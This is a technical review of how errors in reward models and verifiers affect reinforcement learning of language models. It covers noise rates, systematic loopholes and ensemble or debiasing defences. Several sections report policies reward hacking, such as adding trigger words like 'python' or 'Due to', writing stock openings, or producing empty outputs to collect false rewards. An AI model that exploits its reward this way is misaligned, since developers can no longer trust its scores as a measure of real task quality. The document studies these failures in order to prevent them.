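A developer cannot identify the helpful errors in advance without knowing the true reward. To recognise an answer as middling, they must know that a better one exists and roughly how likely the policy is to produce it. If they knew that, they could teach the policy the better answer through supervised fine-tuning. It is more practical to train the policy with several candidate reward models and judge the results independently, though this takes more work than measuring accuracy.

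Such trials may show that a cheap reward model is good enough. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks and found that the checker that agreed best with stronger models didn't always train the best policy. But a very weak checker left their smallest policy well below its untrained score on hard medical questions. They did not identify which errors were responsible, so we can't tell from their results whether any errors helped.

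Beneficial errors also probably don't explain the success of the causal event extractor. Supervised fine-tuning had already brought its exact-match score on the largest dataset to 54%, so for many passages the best answer was not rare. A beneficial error would also only have helped the policy reach good extractions sooner, without stopping it from exploiting a different error, such as a high score for "due to the company".

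## Which reward errors only slow learning, and which mislead it?

Reward errors help learning only under unusual conditions, so for most reward models the more important question is how much harm ordinary errors do. Mathematics and programming are well suited to measuring this harm because a program can check answers almost perfectly. Researchers can add known errors to the checker's verdicts, train a policy on the altered verdicts, and then test it with the original checker.

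### Random errors shrink the signal

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that the checker rewards. Let $b$ be the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that it refuses. Suppose the mistakes are random, so that their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct output then earns $1-b$ on average and an incorrect one earns $a$. The difference is

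$$J=1-a-b.$$

If a share $s$ of the policy's outputs are correct, the average reward is $a+Js$. Training compares each output with this average:

$$\text{correct: }(1-b)-(a+Js)=J(1-s),\qquad \text{incorrect: }a-(a+Js)=-Js.$$

If a fraction $s$ of outputs are correct, a perfect checker would give correct outputs an advantage of $1-s$ and incorrect ones $-s$. Random errors multiply both expected advantages by $J = 1-a-b$, where $a$ is the probability of accepting an incorrect output and $b$ is the probability of rejecting a correct one. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, $J$ is 0.7. If a quarter of the outputs are correct, the average reward is 0.275, and the expected advantages are 0.525 and −0.175 instead of 0.75 and −0.25. The average update keeps its direction but is 70% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker.

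When $J$ is above zero, training should therefore favour correct outputs, but more slowly. At zero there is nothing to learn, and below zero the policy should get worse. $J$ differs from accuracy. If 80% of a policy's outputs are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 80% accurate, but its $J$ is zero.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived these predictions for GRPO and tested them on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over about 10,000 problems, flipping the checker's verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

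| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. Rad and colleagues also predict that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker. The experiment was too short to test this, and the noisy runs had not caught up when it ended.

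A KL penalty would prevent them from fully catching up. With plain rewards, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting odds of a correct output by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the policy starts at 25% correct and $\beta$ is 0.4, it ends at 80% with a perfect checker and at 66% when $J$ is 0.7, however long training lasts. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends above 99% in both cases. So random errors lower the final result when the penalty is strong, as it was in some of the causal extraction runs.

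### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

In the table, false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the gap between correct and incorrect outputs becomes $J/\sigma$.

On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of correct outputs rewards only about 4% of all outputs, and $\sigma$ is 0.19. A checker that instead accepts 70% of incorrect outputs rewards 74% of all outputs, and $\sigma$ is 0.44. In a very large group, the gap is therefore 2.3 times as wide with the false negatives as with the false positives. But the experiment used groups of eight, and with the false negatives nearly three-quarters of those groups would contain no reward. Allowing for this, the gap is only about 25% wider.

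By the same calculation, false negatives do more harm than false positives on problems that the policy usually solves. Rad and colleagues cite their formula for late training to back their result, but it also supports this conclusion. In the formula, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to training time if there are some.

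In another experiment, the more damaging type of random error differed between models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a clean checker, OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy. Random false positives at a rate of 50% lowered this to 87.4%, and false negatives at the same rate lowered it to 80.0%. For Qwen3-1.7B, false positives did slightly more damage, with a final accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.1% for false negatives.

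### Flipping a whole group

Two noisy checkers with the same $J$ can still affect training differently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. For every problem, the policy wrote a group of 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped test results in four ways, each with 10% probability. The table gives the best validation score for each setting, averaged across runs if there were several.

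| What one flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean checker) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors in individual programs, although several settings had only one or two runs.

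The algebra for whole-group flips is simple. A flip changes each reward $r_i$ to $1-r_i$ and the group's mean $m$ to $1-m$. The difference from the mean changes from $r_i-m$ to $-(r_i-m)$, while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage $A_i$ therefore becomes $-A_i$. If flips happen with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.$$

This has the right sign whenever $p$ is below one half. Some updates push the policy backwards, but more of them push it forwards. (The calculation ignores GRPO's clipping and a fixed penalty for answers without a code block.)

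Flipping individual programs' rewards can create reward differences between equally good programs. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, an accurate checker gives them equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. Flipping the whole group's rewards also leaves them equal. But if the checker flips each program's reward independently 10% of the time, 81% of such groups contain at least one flip. If only one program is rejected, it gets an advantage of about −3.9, although it is as good as the rest. These errors cancel over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

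With whole-group noise, Qwen3 8B's score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at the tested rates up to 20%, though the uncertainty at 20% allows for a drop of almost 3 points. At 30% noise, the score was 2 points lower than in the clean runs. At 40%, the best score fell by about 8 points. At 50%, it fell by 30 points but still beat the untrained model's score, probably because the noise didn't affect the penalty for missing code.

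Plesner and colleagues say that their comparisons do not show that noise prevents overfitting or improves generalisation. With the clean checker, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505, while with 10% whole-group noise it ended at 0.542. But there was only one noisy run, and the difference between the final scores could easily be chance.

They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at a score of 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the programs that truly passed, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in more than their error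 rates. Still, the run with the smaller judge looks like over-optimisation, which randomly flipping the test results did not produce.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for $J$ treats errors as random, but a trained reward model repeats its mistakes. If the policy learns to trigger them, the false-positive rate rises during training, and a value of $J$ measured beforehand is no longer valid.

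Egashira and colleagues built loopholes into their arithmetic checker. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy after training with this checker was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. When the word was "Certainly" instead, final accuracy was 64.3%.

The policy learned to put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up a result. Once nearly every output contains the trigger, they all get the same reward and learning stops. In the earlier notation, $a$ has risen to 1 and $J$ has fallen to zero. The policy's accuracy then stays at whatever level it has when writing in that style.

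To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of outputs that contain it. A positive value means that those outputs are better than average. They then tried dozens of three-word triggers with OLMo3-7B, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
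|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with bad answers ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its prompt. A rarer phrase associated with bad answers did little harm because the policy learned to solve the sums without it. Phrases associated with good answers became more frequent and stopped progress early.

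The same loophole can therefore ruin training for one policy and be harmless to another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well with the loophole as with the clean checker.

Reliability matters too. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, neither policy exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean checker. This makes sense because a correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong one containing the trigger earned 0.5 on average, so the policy still had a reason to calculate properly. At 80%, Qwen first got worse and then partly recovered. (An ensemble of reward models may give similar protection if a trick works on only some of its members.)

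Fewer errors can also do more harm. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below, while a second accepted near misses on one side only. The second made fewer mistakes on any given set of outputs but trained worse policies, probably because it consistently pushed them towards answers that were wrong in the same direction.

Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The error only delayed learning, although the result would not suit a developer who wanted answers in English.

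### Judges, leaky tests and wrong answer keys

Researchers planted the loopholes in those experiments, but policies also find them in ordinary language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, by Zhao and colleagues, a policy learned to output just "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, because the judge tended to accept stock openings like this. In another study, Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. On mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

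These are extreme cases of the "due to the company" failure, since the policy no longer attempts the task. The causal event evaluator, by contrast, agrees closely with people. If its 5.92% error rate were the same for valid and invalid extractions, $J$ would be 0.88, and random errors at that rate would barely slow training. But we can't tell from that calculation whether the policy learned to trigger some of the errors.

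Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang on MBPP, whose incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Each gap in the tests was probably specific to one problem, so the policy could not learn a single exploit that worked across problems.

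Wrong reference answers mislead learning because they reward the same mistake every time a question comes up, so repeated visits reinforce the error instead of cancelling it. The harm is greatest if the policy is already inclined to make that mistake. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers with mistakes that the model had made. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

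Wrong answer keys and whole-group flips both affect every output for a question, but a wrong key stays wrong each time the question comes up. Plesner and colleagues redrew the flips each time, so a misleading update was usually followed by a correct one. A reward model trained on machine-made labels, such as the one in the weak causal extraction runs, could repeat an inherited mistake throughout training, so their results are only weak evidence about such a model.

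### The dispute over spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A reward assigned by coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so it should teach the model nothing. A good result from a weak reward model is therefore hard to interpret, because random rewards may have produced much of the same gain.

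Part of the gain from random rewards may come from a starting score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in this and similar papers. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the study, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. From the higher score, the gain would be about 6.5 points instead of 21.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also argues that the baseline was too low, because the prompt format did not suit the untrained model.

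The same paper proposes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards also gave Llama little benefit or made it worse. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards produced stable gains on new problems.

*Spurious Rewards* instead attributes the gains to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can easily reach it, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never can, because its probability can rise by at most 11%. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Even with random rewards, this can strengthen the model's existing behaviours, some of which help it solve problems.

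*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the contamination and clipping explanations. It argues that the effect of clipping is too small, and that strong models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when most answers are right.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. They trained both on the same outputs with the same random rewards, so differences in how many wrong answers were rewarded could not explain the results. When both were trained on the earlier checkpoint's outputs, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When both were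 trained on the later checkpoint's outputs, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9.

The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the 16 runs that gained 4.5 points on average, the best rose from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards therefore sometimes uncovered a skill the model already had, but a developer would need a correct checker to identify the successful run.

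The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A later checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted a way of working that random updates could strengthen, even though it gave no answers.

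No single explanation covers all these results. An experiment with a weak reward should include a run with random rewards and a model from another family. The word-overlap study included a run with random rewards, which did much worse than BLEU, but Da Silva and colleagues' causal extraction study had no such run.

### What the policy already knows

A policy's earlier training also affects how well it learns from weak but informative rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with few examples, with wrong labels, or with rewards calculated from their own outputs. Qwen models did well in mathematics and science, where they had extensive earlier training. Llama models did much worse, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

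When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on only eight mathematics problems, its reward climbed for about 300 steps and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B's reward levelled off after 55 steps, and its score rose by 10.8 points. A reward that rises very quickly may therefore mean that the policy has memorised the training answers.

The experiment with wrong labels supports this. Llama's training reward rose at nearly the same pace whatever share of the labels was wrong, but its test results got worse when at least half were wrong. It had apparently learned the wrong answers. Rewards carry less information than reference answers, which makes memorisation harder. But a policy can still memorise a short answer from rewards alone if the question comes up often enough, even when the reward is faulty.

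Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain Llama's failure. The models differed in whether their written reasoning supported the final answer. After Rahman and colleagues gave the Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it could generalise in all three settings. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect. Improving the policy before reinforcement learning may therefore be a better use of effort than relying on a weak reward to regularise it.

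### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and developers know their rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, the corrected reward is 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. A correct output passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$. An incorrect output averages zero. The correction makes the average rewards correct, but dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies the noise.

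The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It weights a pass by $b$ and a fail by $b-1$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Correct outputs then get an average weight of zero and incorrect ones get −0.7. This still favours correct outputs, because lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of right ones. Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

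The backward correction has no effect if developers apply it before GRPO's usual scaling, which cancels any shift or stretch applied equally to all rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after that step. Egashira and colleagues say the result is effectively a change in the learning rate.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward. It failed on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

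Correcting for a reward model's average error rate does not stop a generative model from exploiting a systematic error. Suppose the reward model accepts 5% of bad extractions, and every bad extraction it accepts begins with "due to". The correction changes the reward for every accepted extraction by the same amount, so "due to the company" still gets the same reward as a correct cause.

Occasionally using a perfect checker can help in such cases. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every tenth step, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed. For the "python" trigger, they had to use it every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

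## How can weak reward models be used to restrain optimisation?

A second reward model might stop a policy from exploiting a mistake that the first keeps repeating, if the second doesn't make the same mistake. The second model need not be good enough to train on alone, because it only has to disagree with the first where the first is wrong. The success of most methods that use weak reward models as a check therefore depends on how different the models' errors are.

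### Scoring by committee

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. If the $k$ members give scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, there are three common ways to combine them:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{penalised}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the members' scores, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. The table applies the rules to two outputs, with $\lambda=0.5$, and adds the median for comparison.

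| Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The two outputs have the same mean score. The worst-case rule scores the output that the members agree on much higher than the disputed one, and the variance penalty scores it slightly higher. The median ranks the disputed output first, which would be a mistake if that output exploits an error shared by two of the members. But if the disputed output is excellent and the third member is wrong, the worst-case rule rejects a good answer.

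The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so all of a member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant. If one member scores everything ten points lower than the others, it always supplies the minimum, and the ensemble is no better than that one model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty during reward training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

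### Do ensembles prevent over-optimisation?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to roughly match how often human annotators disagree.

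The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never fell under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy.

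PPO was harder to restrain. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Apparently, the policy trained on the mean alone was moving towards outputs that some members overrated, and the penalty removed most of the reward for doing so.

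Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the reward models from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They found that using ensembles added to the benefit of size, and conclude that a developer can combine the two improvements. They did not set out to test whether five small models beat one larger model with the same total compute.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This let them compare ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles built from five. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

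For any task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They agreed much less about which output was best. On Reddit summaries and assistant answers, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different outputs from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

When a typical 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of n Reddit summaries, its choice beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models built from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Whether the scores were averaged or combined more cautiously usually mattered less than whether the reward models shared a pretrained model.

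The judge in this comparison was a larger T5 reward model, which ranked 79.5% of held-out summary pairs correctly, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. It was used only as a judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether five weaker models would train a better policy than this stronger one.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and the T5 judge's score then fell in many runs, mostly those with single reward models. With ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, the score fell only when the models were the smallest size. PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which suggests that the judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

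Even the best ensembles don't prevent all reward hacking. About 8% of assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Models trained to summarise news accurately wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case the individual reward models rewarded the same habit, so the ensemble did too.

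### Why a vote can't remove a shared error

Suppose member $i$ gives an output the score

$$r_i=r^*+s+e_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that every member makes, and $e_i$ is the member's own error. The mean is then $r^*+s+\bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of the individual errors, and the worst case is $r^*+s+\min_i e_i$. Adding members makes $\bar e$ smaller if their individual errors are independent, but $s$ stays the same. The variance of the scores depends only on the individual errors, so a variance penalty can't detect $s$ at all.

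For example, five causal extraction evaluators that all overrate "due to" could each give "due to the company" a score of 0.9. The mean and the minimum would both be 0.9 and the variance would be zero, so none of the rules would lower the score, and the generative model could exploit the error.

Changing the random seed makes only some errors differ between the reward models in an ensemble. Pretraining each model separately makes more of them differ, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Training each model on separate labels might help further, but if the annotators all prefer long answers, every model would still learn that preference from new labels by the same people.

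Disagreement between ensemble members is also an unreliable sign that an output is unfamiliar. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with five 8-billion-parameter reward models. They disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on material unlike their training data, namely mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text.

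Sun and colleagues proposed a single reward model that assigns each output a range of plausible scores instead of one number. The model lowers an output's reward when its range overlaps heavily with the ranges for other outputs. They used PPO to train 3-billion-parameter policies separately against this model, a standard reward model, and ensembles of five standard models. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policies' answers with GPT-4o's.

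| Reward | Best win rate | Step at which it peaked |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 47.8% | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 50.3% | 896 |
| One model with a range of scores | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40%, but only the worst-case rule raised it, and by just 1.2 points. A single model with a better estimate of its own uncertainty outperformed the five-model ensemble with roughly a fifth of the compute. The comparison may somewhat favour the new single-model method, because the researchers tried several penalty weights for it but took the ensemble's weight from earlier work.

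### Merging the members into one model

An ensemble of five reward models must score every output five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by giving one network three separate scoring layers. In its experiments, the gold score rose and then fell during 15 epochs of PPO against a single reward model, and using three scoring layers reduced this over-optimisation. But the three scorers share almost all their parameters, so they probably share many errors.

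Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, a method first released in December 2025, merge the members before the policy trains. They start from a fine-tuned language model and copy parts of its layers to make eight "experts". One expert processes every token, while a small router chooses which of the other seven to use. After training the whole network on preferences, they average the experts' parameters:

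$$\Theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Theta_0+\sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e=1-\alpha.$$

Here $\Theta_0$ is the shared expert, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.75. The method learns the weights $g_e$ from 1,000 preference pairs. The result is an ordinary reward model of the original size. It takes about twice as long to train as a standard one but scores outputs just as fast. An ensemble of four takes about four times as long both to train and to score outputs.

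In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with the best merged reward model won 36.4% of comparisons against the standard reward model's policy and lost 21.3%. Against the policy from an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. A merged version that used four experts per token instead of six lost to the same ensemble more often than it won, so the evidence that merging beats ensembling is fairly weak.

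The standard reward model was also a poor baseline. When Fu and Xue trained the same kind of model on another set of preferences about helpfulness, it ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing. Their 13-billion-parameter gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated, so it may have missed errors that they all inherited. Fu and Xue did not use the gold model as a training reward for comparison.

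Merging did not prevent over-optimisation either. The gold score peaked and ended higher than with the standard reward model, well above it by the end, but still fell after its peak. With six experts per token, the unmerged network's gold score peaked lower but generally kept rising throughout training. Averaging the parameters therefore seems to have removed some of the protection that the separate experts provided. The result also depended on $\alpha$. At 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell.

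### Disagreement as an alarm in image generation

A developer can use the weak models' disagreement to decide where to apply a KL penalty, instead of adding their scores to the reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators. One of its proxy rewards checks whether an image contains the text specified in the prompt, so a policy can satisfy it with legible writing on a noisy, blurred picture.

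Two small auxiliary models watch for this. One scores visual appeal, and the other learned from human preferences between images. Neither would be a useful reward for spelling, but both can notice an ugly picture. For each image $x$, the method calculates

$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2},$$

where each $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ beats on one model's score. Using ranks avoids the problem of different scales. If an image beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary scores, $U$ is 0.70. An equally legible image that beats 85% and 75% on the auxiliary scores has a $U$ of 0.15. The gate applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest $U$, about a tenth of the batch.

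The method also periodically replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current one, so that the penalty doesn't hold back a policy that has improved. To encourage variety, a separate component multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, as measured by a vision model.

The table shows results for two proxy rewards, legible text after 600 training steps and correct objects after 2,000. HPSv3 is a learned measure of human preference that was not used in training. The two plain GRPO rows come from runs without the usual division by the standard deviation, a change that slightly reduced reward hacking by itself.

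| Method | Text score | HPSv3 | Diversity | Object score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Gate and updated reference | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full method with variety component | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

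The gate and updated reference kept nearly all the gain in the proxy reward and recovered more than half of the lost quality. They always appear together in the table, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding the variety component then improved both diversity and HPSv3, so the alarm explains only part of the full method's results.

Applying a KL penalty to every image still gave the highest HPSv3 scores, although the policy learned the tasks less well. On the object task, the full method also ended with a lower HPSv3 score than the untrained model, so some reward hacking probably remained. He and colleagues list the two auxiliary scores among their "unseen" measures of quality, but these scores controlled the gate, so HPSv3 is the safer measure.

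The researchers did not train against a stronger single reward model such as HPSv3. When they added the auxiliary scores to the reward, each with a weight of 0.1, the policy learned to write legible text more slowly. Using the weak models only as a warning signal has another likely advantage, since the policy gets no direct reward for exploiting their errors. But an image that all three models overrate has a low $U$ and escapes the penalty. Each update of the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, so small errors could still add up.

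### A weak model that learns only the shortcut

A weak model can also help by absorbing a known bias while the main reward model trains. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach against the tendency of reward models to favour long answers. It trains two models together on human comparisons, a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" expert with 560 million. The bias-only expert is smaller and has a higher learning rate because small models trained quickly tend to pick up simple patterns. Random noise added to its input obscures the meaning of an answer but not its length.

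Their objective combines the two experts' scores before comparing the preferred answer $y_w$ with the rejected one $y_l$:

$$\hat r=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\log r_{\text{main}}+\log r_{\text{bias}}\big),\qquad \text{loss}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is a product of experts, because adding logarithms multiplies the scores. A simplified version shows why it should work. Let $\Delta_{\text{main}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ be each expert's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and let the loss be $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}}+\Delta_{\text{bias}})$. The push on the main expert is then $1-\sigma(\Delta_{\text{main}}+\Delta_{\text{bias}})$.

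Suppose the bias-only expert gives the longer answer odds of 3 to 1, and the main expert has no preference yet. Training then pushes the main expert towards the answer people preferred, with a strength of 0.25 if that was the longer answer and 0.75 if it was the shorter one. Without the bias-only expert, the strength would be 0.5 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns most from comparisons that length doesn't predict. After reward training, the developers discard the bias-only expert and run PPO with the main one alone.

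On one of the two datasets, answers from the policy based on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 513 in length before PPO. The average rose to 689 after PPO with a standard reward model, but only to 586 with the debiased one. Compared directly with the standard policy, the debiased policy scored 57.5% with human judges and 59.6% with GPT-4, counting a tie as half a win. The human comparison used a limited number of samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

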